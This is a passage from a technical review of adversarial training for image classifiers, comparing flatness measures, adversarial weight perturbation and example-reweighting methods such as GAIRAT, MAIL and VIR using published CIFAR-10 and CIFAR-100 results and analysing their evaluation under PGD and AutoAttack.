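*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) replaced visual judgement of flatness with two measurements on test images. Average-case flatness is the mean rise in adversarial loss over ten random weight perturbations, and worst-case flatness is the largest rise that a joint attack on images and weights can find. Lower values of either measure mean a flatter landscape. Both limit the perturbation relative to each layer's norm, as AWP does, but the limit is 0.5 times the norm for random perturbations and 0.00075 times for adversarial ones.

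Across the CIFAR-10 networks of Stutz and colleagues, average-case flatness had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with adversarial test loss, and a rank correlation of 0.87. Worst-case flatness, which is closer to what AWP optimises, had a Pearson correlation of 0.54. Stutz and colleagues note that the worst-case measure is more sensitive to the chosen limit and so less comparable across methods.

The table gives some of their results for ResNet-18. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 test images, and robust accuracy here is 100% minus their reported error rate. Both flatness values come from networks at the end of training.

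| Method | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness | Robust accuracy, end of training | Robust accuracy, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 1.21 | 6.48 | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| MART | 0.73 | 3.17 | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 1.80 | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 2.25 | 43.3% | 46.6% |
| AT with AWP | 0.35 | 2.68 | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| AT with extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 1.20 | 51.1% | 51.1% |

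The broad trend supports the flatness argument, and AWP improves both measures. But Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions, has the flattest landscape on average and is less robust than AWP. Training on extra unlabelled images gives almost the same average-case flatness as AWP, but robust accuracy is five points higher.

The correlations also concern loss, which does not always change with accuracy. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3. Overfitted networks often have higher adversarial losses because they assign high probability to wrong classes. Stutz and colleagues found that reducing the loss while it is above 2.3 has little effect on the number of errors. Part of the correlations may therefore reflect confidence, since larger differences between class scores can raise both the loss and its sensitivity to the model weights.

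A later and larger comparison, *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, found a much less consistent relationship between flatness and the robust generalization gap. Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, with and without AWP, varying the architecture, training method, batch size and amount of data. They then compared each measure with the gap under PGD-10. Most flatness measures predicted the gap poorly, and sharper networks sometimes had smaller gaps. For average-case flatness, the overall rank correlation was −0.36, the opposite of the expected sign. One PAC-Bayes measure, calculated on adversarial images, did better, with a correlation of 0.59.

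Stutz and colleagues related flatness mainly to test loss among variants of AT, while Kim and colleagues related it to the gap and included networks trained without adversarial examples. Such networks have almost no robustness on training or test images, so their gap is small however sharp they are. In the larger study, networks that fitted their attacked training images better tended to have a larger gap, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between adversarial training loss and the gap. This suggests that flatness often correlates with the gap because both depend on how closely the network has fitted those images.

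Walter and colleagues give a mathematical reason for caution. For the network's last layer of weights, with class probabilities p_j and input features φ, their measure of sharpness for one image is

$$\|w\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

In a two-class problem, the sum is 0.5 when the probabilities are equal and about 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Confidence alone makes the second case 25 times flatter, whichever class is correct. In their experiments, attacks often moved images into large flat regions where the network was confidently wrong. They prove that flatness limits the rise in loss near an image but does not guarantee robustness further away. AWP has some protection against this problem because it minimises the loss as well as its sharpness, and a confident error has a high loss.

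### Weight attacks without input attacks

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) perturbs the model weights in a loss-raising direction before each update, as AWP does, but trains on clean images. AWP amounts to AT combined with SAM, except that the original SAM limits the size of the weight perturbation across the whole network, while AWP limits it for each layer. If flat loss landscapes themselves made networks robust, SAM should provide robustness without any input attack.

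Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) reported in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* that SAM alone improves robustness to a degree. On CIFAR-100 with an L-infinity bound of 1/255, SAM raised robust accuracy from 13.6% to 28.3%. At 2/255, it reached 6.5%, compared with 50.4% for adversarial training at the usual bound of 8/255.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, extended the comparison to AWP. They used AutoAttack with an L2 bound of 32/255, which limits the overall length of the change. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that length alters each colour value by only about 0.6 of a level, so these figures don't measure robustness at 8/255.

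| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, L2 bound 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.5% | 31.7% |
| SAM | 94.7% | 51.8% |
| AT at 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% |
| AWP at 8/255 | 82.0% | 80.1% |

SAM gives some protection against very small input changes without lowering clean accuracy, but it does not replace the input attack. The same paper offers an explanation based on a simplified linear classifier, in which one input feature is reliable under attack and many others are useful but fragile, meaning an attack can easily reverse them. AT multiplies the relative influence of the reliable feature by η/(η − ε), where η is the average strength of the fragile features and ε is the attack bound. If ε is half of η, the influence doubles. A small weight perturbation of size s multiplies it by only about 1 + 2s²/3, or 1.007 when s is 0.1. In this model, the weight attack also shifts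 the classifier toward the reliable feature, but much less than the input attack does.

### Does AWP do more than stop overfitting?

Yu and colleagues dispute that resistance to weight changes is valuable in itself. They trained PreAct ResNet-18 using AWP with perturbation sizes γ from one-eighth to eight times the standard value and measured robustness under PGD-20. Small perturbations raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, but large ones lowered it considerably. They attribute the drop to the network using up capacity on resisting weight changes, and conclude that AWP's gain is "mainly due to suppressing robust overfitting".

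They also computed the weight perturbation from selected groups of examples. Using only adversarial examples with small loss was enough to eliminate robust overfitting. Using only those with large loss did not prevent it and made the network less robust. This is awkward for a simple flatness argument, which gives no reason to prefer some examples to others. It fits better with the view that AWP stops the network from memorising images it already classifies easily. (Robust weight perturbation, their variant of AWP, builds on this result.)

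AWP does more than prevent the late decline in robustness, because it still improves on AT when both are measured at their best checkpoints. Wu and colleagues found best-checkpoint accuracies under PGD-20 of 52.8% for AT and 55.4% for AWP. Mixup, cutout and weight penalties did no better than early stopping. Yu and colleagues also found that AWP raised robust accuracy, from 45.1% to 54.6% at the end of training and from 52.3% to 55.5% at the best checkpoint. The gain at the best checkpoint is about a third of the gain at the end of training.

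The remaining third does not prove that AWP has a separate benefit. AT's best checkpoint comes shortly after the learning rate falls, when further training still improves the fit but overfitting has begun to outweigh that improvement. Training robustness is already about 60% by then, several points above test robustness. By holding overfitting back, AWP can let the network benefit from more training at the lower learning rate and reach a higher peak. Suppressing overfitting would then explain both parts of the gain, if that includes overfitting before the peak as well as after it.

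AWP's advantage over early stopping is also less certain under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. Stutz and colleagues found that AWP led AT by 8.5 points at the end of training but by only 1.0 point with early stopping. With 1,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a one-point lead could easily be chance. They also found that AWP did not prevent overfitting when the weight perturbation was too small.

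### What flatness leaves unexplained

A single flatness value does not show which images lose their robustness, or why. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracked individual test images from the best checkpoint to the last. Those that lost robustness were generally still classified correctly without an attack. The network had kept the features it needed to recognise them, but the decision boundary had moved closer to them. The paper attributes this to the network memorising noise in particular training images, which distorts the boundary around other images. AWP might make such memorising harder, but so might any method that limits how closely the network fits its training images.

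Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that overfitting networks drop features shared between classes because the usual labels give every wrong class a probability of 0. Knowledge distillation, which trains on another network's probabilities instead, can give similar classes some probability. They found that AT with distillation kept its shared features to the end of training and overfitted much less. AWP leaves the labels unchanged, so if they are right, it would have to preserve shared features in some other way or help for a different reason.

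Another explanation involves abrupt changes in the slope of the adversarial loss, which occur when a tiny change in the model weights makes a different altered image the worst one. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark study, summarises work by Xiao and colleagues showing that these jumps add a term proportional to their size to the theoretical bound on the generalization gap. A plot of the loss along a random direction, averaged over many images, can look smooth and flat even when the slope for individual images jumps.

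*Does Order Matter* (2026) lists other approaches, including the larger amount of data that robust learning needs and limits on what networks of a given size can represent. More data could also explain why Stutz and colleagues got a much more robust network with extra unlabelled images than with AWP, though the two networks had almost the same average-case flatness.

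## How much does weight perturbation add to AT and TRADES?

In Wu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with a small network, AWP raised AT's robust accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.6 percentage points at the best checkpoint and by 10.3 points at the end of training. On a larger network under AutoAttack, it added 1.4 points to AT and 3.1 to TRADES. Other groups have since found similar gains for TRADES, but their gains for AT range from about 1.5 to 3.1 points.

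### ResNet-18 under PGD-20

Wu and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18 using AT, with and without AWP, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits). They trained for 200 epochs and repeated each run five times, with γ set to 0.01 and PGD-10 as the training attack. The attacks had either the usual L-infinity bound of 8/255 or an L2 bound of 128/255.

| Dataset and bound | AT, best | With AWP, best | Gain | AT, last | With AWP, last | Gain |
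|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 52.79% | 55.39% | 2.60 | 44.44% | 54.73% | 10.29 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 27.22% | 30.71% | 3.49 | 20.82% | 30.28% | 9.46 |
| SVHN, L-infinity | 53.36% | 59.12% | 5.76 | 44.49% | 55.87% | 11.38 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 69.15% | 72.69% | 3.54 | 65.93% | 72.08% | 6.15 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 41.33% | 45.60% | 4.27 | 35.27% | 44.66% | 9.39 |
| SVHN, L2 | 66.87% | 72.57% | 5.70 | 65.03% | 67.73% | 2.70 |

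The gains are large compared with the variation between runs, whose standard deviation never exceeded 0.40 points. But Wu and colleagues chose the best checkpoints by their accuracy on the test images, which makes their reported accuracies somewhat too high. Under a stricter comparison, AWP's last checkpoint, which was not selected this way, still beats AT's best in all six rows, by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity bound and by 0.9 to 3.3 points in the other five.

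Yu and colleagues repeated all six comparisons and found gains of 3.1 to 6.3 points at the best checkpoint. On CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity bound, AWP reached 55.54%, almost exactly the original figure.

On SVHN with the L2 bound, AWP increased robust overfitting, contrary to the usual account of its effect. AT lost 1.8 points between its best and last checkpoints, while AT with AWP lost 4.8. Yu and colleagues saw the same pattern, with losses of 1.5 and 4.4 points. AWP raised the peak accuracy more than the final accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with their view that its gain comes mainly from suppressing robust overfitting.

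AWP can also lower accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity bound, clean accuracy at the best checkpoint fell 3.6 points, from 85.57% to 82.00%, while robust accuracy rose 2.6 points. Raising β in TRADES also trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy, without any weight perturbation, so the robust gain alone overstates the improvement here. Under the same bound, clean accuracy fell 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 but rose on SVHN. With the L2 bound, it rose on all three datasets.

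### A larger network and stronger attacks

For their main comparison, Wu and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with γ = 0.005. They tested the networks with PGD, AutoAttack, FGSM, C&W and SPSA. FGSM takes a single gradient step. Their version of C&W is PGD with a loss based on the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. SPSA estimates gradients using only the network's outputs.

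| Attack | AT | AT with AWP | Gain | TRADES | TRADES-AWP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.76% | 62.90% | 1.14 | 61.32% | 63.49% | 2.17 |
| PGD-20 | 56.10% | 58.14% | 2.04 | 56.33% | 59.27% | 2.94 |
| PGD-100 | 55.79% | 57.94% | 2.15 | 56.07% | 59.12% | 3.05 |
| C&W | 54.19% | 55.96% | 1.77 | 54.20% | 57.07% | 2.87 |
| SPSA | 61.40% | 62.65% | 1.25 | 61.10% | 63.85% | 2.75 |
| AutoAttack | 52.60% | 54.04% | 1.44 | 53.08% | 56.17% | 3.09 |

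With AWP, AT correctly classified 144 more of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, and TRADES classified 309 more. Clean accuracy on this network fell by only 0.5 points with AT. With TRADES it rose by 0.7 points, so AWP improved both robust and clean accuracy there.

AWP also improves robustness under SPSA and AutoAttack, so it is unlikely to work only by depriving PGD of a useful gradient. However, AT's gain is about 30% smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, while TRADES's gain is no smaller.

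### Does TRADES really gain twice as much?

Three later papers provide a check on the AutoAttack results for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. Each proposes a new method and compares it with AWP, so the authors had no reason to overstate AWP's robustness, though they may have tuned AWP less carefully than their own methods.

*Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) has no separate row for AWP on this network, but its text reports that the paper's own method combined with AWP scored 2.79 points higher than AT with AWP. The combination reached 56.71%, so AT with AWP must have reached about 53.9%.

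| Experiment | AT | AT with AWP | Gain | TRADES | TRADES-AWP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 52.60% | 54.04% | 1.44 | 53.08% | 56.17% | 3.09 |
| Yu and colleagues | 52.18% | 53.63% | 1.45 | 52.64% | 55.32% | 2.68 |
| Kanai and colleagues | 51.9% | 55.0% | 3.1 | 52.9% | 55.6% | 2.7 |
| *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization* | 51.92% | 53.9% | 2.0 | 53.07% | not given | not given |

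Weight perturbation adds 2.7 to 3.1 points to TRADES. Its gain for AT varies more, by a factor of two, and is slightly larger than the gain for TRADES in Kanai and colleagues' experiment.

The training set-up may explain much of this. Wu and colleagues' public code uses different set-ups for AT with AWP and TRADES-AWP. The TRADES set-up does not standardise pixel values, and it starts AWP only after ten epochs. Kanai and colleagues found that AT with AWP is more robust in the TRADES set-up, so they used that set-up for both. They also set γ to 0.01 for AT, twice the value in the 2020 experiment on this network.

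They did not report which of these changes mattered. Their plain AT baseline still used standardised images, so some of the 3.1 points may come from the set-up rather than from AWP. With AWP, the choice between AT and TRADES made little difference. TRADES-AWP led AT-AWP by 0.6 points, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.2 over three runs.

The losses themselves may explain some of the difference. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, AWP added about 3.1 points to both AT and TRADES under PGD-20. Under C&W it added 1.3 points to AT and 2.3 to TRADES, and under AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD-20, it added 1.5 and 2.7. AT's gain under AutoAttack was therefore less than half its gain under PGD-20.

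AT with AWP uses cross-entropy to attack the images and to perturb and update the model weights, and PGD-20 also uses it at test time. Cross-entropy depends on the scores of all the classes, so training can lower it by pushing down the scores of several unlikely classes without changing the gap between the correct class and its closest rival. That gap decides whether an image is misclassified, and C&W and parts of AutoAttack target it directly. TRADES uses the divergence to attack its training images, which may make its gains less specific to cross-entropy attacks. These experiments did not test this explanation.

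### How far to trust the AutoAttack figures

For each method and attack, Wu and colleagues report the highest robust accuracy at any checkpoint. The PGD-20 and AutoAttack figures in one column may therefore come from different checkpoints. Picking the best checkpoint raises every method's figures, so much of the effect should cancel when one method's figure is subtracted from another's.

For TRADES under AutoAttack, the benefit from selection may not cancel. The baseline of 53.08% is the same figure Croce and Hein obtained for the published TRADES network, and Wu and colleagues say they compared against leaderboard results. The baseline therefore probably comes from that network, which nobody had selected for its accuracy under AutoAttack. If so, only the AWP result benefited from selection. The baseline is still sound, since the three later papers obtained between 52.6% and 53.1% for TRADES.

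Kanai and colleagues chose their checkpoints by accuracy under PGD, then ran AutoAttack on them and got 55.6% for TRADES-AWP. They said they could not reproduce the original result, although they had not modified the code, and suggest this may be because they averaged over runs. But Wu and colleagues also refer to five runs, so the different rule for choosing checkpoints is at least as plausible an explanation. All three results for TRADES-AWP fall between 55.3% and 56.2%.

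The evidence under AutoAttack is thinner for ResNet-18, where the one-point lead that Stutz and colleagues found with early stopping could be chance.

### Other data and newer tests

The gain in percentage points is smaller on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* reports that AWP raised AT's accuracy under AutoAttack from 17.91% to 18.68% over three runs with ResNet-18. The standard deviations were 0.12 and 0.17 points, so the gain of 0.77 points is probably real. Relative to AT alone, AWP made 4.3% more images robust, a larger increase than the 2.7% in Wu and colleagues' AutoAttack test of AT on CIFAR-10.

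Two features of that experiment may have reduced AWP's gain. Training lasted 110 epochs instead of 200, which left less time for the overfitting that AWP counters. The experiment also used AWP's original settings, although a dataset with 200 classes might need a different γ.

*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that grow during training, but one of its comparison runs on CIFAR-10 keeps ResNet-18 at a fixed size and adds a smoothing term to AT's loss. This raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 51.70% to 56.05% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. The term perturbs the weights with γ = 0.01, but it also smooths more strongly around the images most vulnerable to attack, so the gain of 4.35 points cannot be attributed to AWP alone. Ye and colleagues did not test this run with AutoAttack.

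*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares several newer gradient attacks with AutoAttack on existing AWP networks. On a CIFAR-100 network, the strongest of the newer attacks left 29.28% of images robust, and AutoAttack left 28.86%. On a network trained for an L2 bound, both left 73.66%. The newer attacks found no weakness that AutoAttack had missed, which supports the accuracy figures for AWP networks. These tests do not measure how much AWP added, because that requires a matching network trained without it.

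### Perturbation size, steps and cost

On ResNet-18, Wu and colleagues found clear gains for both AT and TRADES with γ between 0.001 and 0.005. The best value differed between the two methods, but their useful ranges overlapped, so a setting that works for one is a reasonable starting point for the other. In a separate test, AT improved with γ up to 0.01. Smaller perturbations hardly flattened the loss landscape. Measuring perturbation size with the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) instead of the L2 norm made almost no difference.

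The best γ for AT is uncertain. The paper reports 55.39% for γ = 0.01 in one place and for γ = 0.005 in another, with identical clean accuracies and standard deviations. Both entries probably come from the same runs, with one mislabelled.

Extra steps in the weight attack barely improve AWP, probably because the loss is close to linear over such a small distance, so later steps would point in nearly the same direction as the first.

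Extra steps did help Yu and colleagues' robust weight perturbation. Accuracy rose until about seven steps and then levelled off. The method rechecks at each step which examples have a small enough loss to include, so the examples that determine the perturbation's direction can change between steps.

AWP's default version lengthens training by about 8%, close to the 9% expected from adding one pass to AT's eleven. A second cycle of input attack and weight attack would bring the total to 23 passes, roughly twice as many as AT. The relative increase is larger when the input attack has fewer steps. With a one-step attack, AT needs two passes and AWP adds a third, a 50% increase.

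### Random perturbation and other regularisers

Random weight perturbation lowers robustness when it is large enough to flatten the loss landscape, and smaller random perturbations do not help either. When Wu and colleagues varied the γ of the random perturbation from 0.0001 to 0.3, AT's test robustness hardly changed.

Direction matters so much because the model has so many weights. In a layer with two million weights, a random direction typically has only about 1/1,400 of its length along the gradient. To a first approximation, a random perturbation must therefore be about 1,400 times as long as AWP's to change the loss by the same amount, and half of all random directions lower the loss. In a network already trained with AT, random perturbations raised the loss noticeably only at γ = 1, and still by less than AWP did at γ = 0.005.

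Wu and colleagues also compared AWP with four common remedies for overfitting, using settings that Rice and colleagues had tuned. The L1 and L2 penalties keep the weights small, and the L2 penalty amounts to stronger weight decay. The table gives averages over five runs with PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under PGD-20 with the L-infinity bound.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Clean accuracy at best |
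|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 52.79% | 44.44% | 85.57% |
| AT with L1 penalty | 51.95% | 48.76% | 82.77% |
| AT with L2 penalty | 51.60% | 47.37% | 81.05% |
| AT with cutout | 52.78% | 50.37% | 80.99% |
| AT with mixup | 52.87% | 49.76% | 78.76% |
| AT with AWP | 55.39% | 54.73% | 82.00% |

All four remedies reduced the late decline, but none raised the best robust accuracy by more than 0.1 points. They also lowered clean accuracy, and all except the L1 penalty lowered it more than AWP did. With the L2 bound on the attack, mixup raised the best robust accuracy by about one point and AWP raised it by 3.5. The two penalties left the network less robust than plain AT even at the end of training, but Wu and colleagues had reused the settings tuned for the L-infinity bound.

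AWP also tends to shrink the model weights. Wu and colleagues found smaller weights in the deeper layers with AWP than with AT alone, and weights of similar size in the shallower layers. The smaller weights are unlikely to explain AWP's gain, because the L1 and L2 penalties shrink the weights directly and do not raise the best robust accuracy.

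## How does reweighting examples work, and does it improve robustness by itself?

Reweighting multiplies each training image's loss by an example weight. The best-known methods give larger weights to images near the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, they raise accuracy under PGD by several points but lower it under AutoAttack, by 8 to 11 points for GAIRAT. Some later methods avoid this drop and improve on TRADES by 1.5 to 2.6 points, although part of that gain probably comes from a stronger penalty rather than from weighting images unequally.

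### Why images near the boundary might matter more

In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) conclude that a network should use its limited capacity on the images that most affect where the decision boundary lies. Ordinary training lets a ResNet-18 fit every clean CIFAR-10 image, but 100 epochs of AT leave many attacked training images misclassified, even in larger networks. AT needs far more capacity because it has to keep the prediction constant throughout a neighbourhood of each image, while ordinary training only has to fit single points.

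They call an image "attackable" if it lies close to the boundary and "guarded" if it lies far away. As AT proceeds, the number of guarded images grows, with a sudden jump when the learning rate first drops. The network learns little from each guarded image, but together these images may outweigh the attackable ones. In their view, this causes robust overfitting. A similar idea underlies the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier in which the examples nearest the boundary determine its position.

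Cross-entropy already gives badly classified images larger gradients, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that a further multiplier is needed in AT. Because AT always trains on the highest-loss version of each image, they argue, the network learns to prevent high losses in general, and the size of the loss separates important images from unimportant ones less clearly than in ordinary training.

The reweighted form of AT is

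$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i\big),\qquad \omega_i\ge 0,\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\omega_i=1$$

where ω_i is the example weight of image i. Setting every ω_i to 1 gives AT. Because the average stays at 1, some images can gain influence only if others lose it.

### How the methods set an example weight

GAIRAT, the method of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, measures the distance to the boundary by counting PGD steps. Let κ be the number of steps that the attack needs before the network misclassifies the image, and K the number of steps it may take. Before rescaling, the example weight is

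$$\omega=\tfrac12\Big[1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big]$$

With the usual settings, λ = −1 and K = 10, the result is close to 1 for images that the network misclassifies within two attack steps. It then drops to 0.88 at three steps, 0.50 at four, 0.12 at five and 0.02 at six. An image that the network misclassifies without any attack has κ = 0 and gets the largest example weight.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) object in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* that a step count is crude and unstable. It can take only eleven values when K is 10. An image that the network first misclassifies on the tenth step also gets the same count as one it never misclassifies, because GAIRAT's algorithm stops checking before the last step takes effect. The count also depends on the path the attack takes. In one of their examples, PGD stalled and failed to fool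 the network in 50 steps, while a version with momentum and a better step size succeeded at step 15.

Their method, MAIL, uses the network's probabilities on the attacked image instead. The probability margin PM is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class, and the example weight before rescaling is

$$\omega=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma_m(\mathrm{PM}-\beta_m)}}$$

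For AT, MAIL uses a slope γ_m of 10 and an offset β_m of −0.5. An attacked image exactly on the boundary (PM = 0) then gets a weight of only 0.007, and the weight reaches 0.5 only at PM = −0.5. MAIL therefore favours images that the attack can push well into the wrong class.

Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, combine two quantities in their method, VIR. One is the vulnerability of the clean image, which is high when the network has little confidence in the true class. The other is the discrepancy between the clean and attacked predictions:

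$$\omega=\alpha_v\,e^{-\gamma_v\,p_y(x)}\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)+\beta_v$$

The constant β_v is a floor that keeps the easiest images from losing all influence. For AT, the settings are α_v = 7, γ_v = 10 and β_v = 0.007. Unlike in TRADES, the divergence serves only as a multiplier, and the model is not trained to reduce it.

Two images in a three-class problem show how much the formulas differ. The attack fools the network on the hard image after two steps but never fools it on the easy one.

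| | Hard image | Easy image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean probabilities (true class first) | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Probabilities under attack | 0.15, 0.75, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
| PGD steps κ | 2 | 10 |
| Probability margin PM | −0.60 | 0.70 |
| GAIRAT example weight | 0.982 | 0.000006 |
| MAIL example weight | 0.731 | 0.000006 |
| VIR example weight | 0.0235 | 0.0070 |

GAIRAT weights the hard image about 160,000 times as heavily as the easy one, and MAIL about 120,000 times as heavily. If a batch held equal numbers of the two kinds, rescaling would give each hard image an example weight of 2 and each easy image a weight near 0. VIR weights the hard image only 3.3 times as heavily because of its floor.

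VIR's published algorithm does not rescale the example weights to average 1. Both images in the table therefore count for less than 3% of what they would under AT, which resembles an extra cut in the learning rate. Fakorede and colleagues did not run AT with an equally reduced loss, so they cannot separate the effect of weighting examples differently from the effect of shrinking the loss.

All three methods begin with a burn-in period in which every example weight is 1, because the boundary of a barely trained network poorly predicts which images will be hard later. The period usually lasts until the first cut in the learning rate. In VIR, reweighting starts at epoch 76 of 115.

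Entropy-weighted adversarial training (EWAT), which Kim, Tack and colleagues proposed in 2021, weights examples by the entropy of the network's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. Entropy is zero when the network gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. Kanai and colleagues describe EWAT as giving larger weights to images with higher entropy. Its developers had found high entropy in networks trained with GAIRAT and MART and took this to be the cause of those networks' weakness against strong attacks.

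### PGD and AutoAttack disagree

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found in their own tests on a WideResNet-32-10 that GAIRAT raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 51.96% to 57.81% at the best checkpoint and from 46.73% to 53.76% at the end of training. Clean accuracy fell by about one point. If those figures measured true robustness, GAIRAT would have been a larger improvement over AT than MART or TRADES.

Fakorede and colleagues compared the methods under a wider range of attacks, using WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10.

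| Test | AT | GAIRAT | MAIL | VIR with AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.17% | 85.24% | 84.83% | 87.13% |
| FGSM | 61.68% | 62.67% | 64.09% | 64.71% |
| PGD-100 | 54.45% | 57.09% | 58.86% | 59.82% |
| C&W | 55.17% | 44.96% | 51.26% | 56.11% |
| SPSA | 61.05% | 52.15% | 59.24% | 62.59% |
| Square Attack | 60.12% | 51.97% | 58.34% | 60.51% |
| AutoAttack | 51.90% | 42.29% | 47.10% | 51.94% |

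Compared with AT, GAIRAT gains 2.6 points under PGD-100 but loses 9.6 under AutoAttack, and MAIL gains 4.4 but loses 4.8. Both methods do better than AT under FGSM and PGD, the two attacks that use cross-entropy gradients, and worse under every other attack in the table. SPSA and Square Attack use only the network's outputs, yet both fool the GAIRAT network more often than PGD-100 does. An attacker with less information should not do better, so PGD must be following misleading gradients.

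MAIL's figures in this comparison probably come from a smaller network, WideResNet-32-10. Its scores on clean images and under PGD-100, C&W and AutoAttack match those that Wang, Liu and colleagues published for that network, down to the standard deviations. In their experiment, AT reached only 48.46% under AutoAttack, and MAIL scored 1.4 points lower. In later reruns on WideResNet-34-10, MAIL scored 5.2 points below AT in *Memorization Weights for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Hong and Zhao, 2023) and 8.6 points below it in Kanai and colleagues' experiment. GAIRAT's gap to AT varied less across the same three experiments, at 8.2, 11.1 and 10.1 points.

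Even the gain under PGD depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, Fakorede and colleagues found that GAIRAT lowered accuracy under PGD-100 from 28.57% to 25.74% and under AutoAttack from 24.75% to 17.57%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that GAIRAT does not resist all attacks equally well. They attributed this to a mismatch between PGD in training and other attacks in testing, and wrote that no one should expect a defence trained on one attack to stop every other. But AT also trains only on PGD, and in the table above it does slightly better under C&W than under PGD-100, so the mismatch alone cannot explain why GAIRAT loses 12 points between the same two attacks.

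### Scaling the scores exposes the weakness

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* that a very small change to PGD undoes GAIRAT's advantage. They multiplied the network's raw scores by 10 before computing the cross-entropy, which doesn't change its decisions, and used the resulting gradient to alter the image.

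GAIRAT's accuracy fell from 53.76% to 43.89% under PGD-20, and from 50.32% to 43.27% under a longer attack that restarts from five random points. Across multipliers from 0.01 to 100, AT was weakest at 1, which is the ordinary attack, while GAIRAT was weakest at 10. Adding steps to the ordinary attack hardly affected GAIRAT, so testing only with longer PGD would have missed the problem.

Hitaj and colleagues explain this by gradient masking, in which a defence hides the useful gradient from the attacker without removing the vulnerability. The formula for the gradient shows one way in which scaling can help. With z_k for the raw score of class k and p_k for its probability,

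$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=\sum_{k\ne y}p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

The attack moves the image towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. If the scores are close together, all the wrong classes have similar influence and the attack moves in a compromise direction. For example, if the two highest-scoring wrong classes differ in score by 0.2, the first has 1.2 times as much influence as the second. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the difference to 2 and the ratio to 7.4, so the attack moves towards the nearest boundary. C&W targets the highest-scoring wrong class directly, which would explain why it succeeds without scaling.

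### Reweighting shrinks the logit margins of easy images

Kanai and colleagues looked for the cause in the logit margin, the true class's raw score minus the highest score of any other class. When this margin is small, an attack can reverse the decision by changing the scores only slightly. Suppose that a change of size ε in the image can alter the score of class k by at most L_k ε. Then no attack within the bound can succeed if the margin on the clean image exceeds (L_y + L_max) ε, where y is the true class and L_max is the largest of these constants. If both constants were 40, a margin above about 2.5 would be enough at ε = 8/255.

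When a ResNet-18 is trained on CIFAR-10 with AT, the histogram of its margins on the attacked training images has two peaks, one of easy images with large margins and one of hard images with margins near zero. After training with GAIRAT, MAIL or MART instead, the histogram has a single sharp peak near zero. Reweighting brought the easy images closer to the decision boundary without moving the hard ones away from it.

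The second effect is unsurprising given the example weights in the worked example. An image whose loss has almost no weight can move towards the boundary while barely raising the training objective, until its example weight rises again. New images that resemble it then become vulnerable too. Small margins also mean that the scores are close together, which gives high entropy and the diffuse gradients that make PGD less effective.

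Fakorede and colleagues reached a similar view by testing parts of VIR on ResNet-18. AT alone scored 51.58% under PGD-100 and 47.92% under AutoAttack. Using only the vulnerability factor as the example weight raised PGD-100 accuracy to 54.50% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 45.48%, the same pattern as in GAIRAT. With both factors but no floor, the figures were 57.20% and 47.32%. Adding the floor of 0.007 lowered PGD-100 accuracy by 0.8 points and raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.9.

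### The one-vs-the-rest loss

Giving a hard image more influence should at least enlarge its own margin. Kanai and colleagues argue that with cross-entropy this works poorly, and they propose a different loss for hard images:

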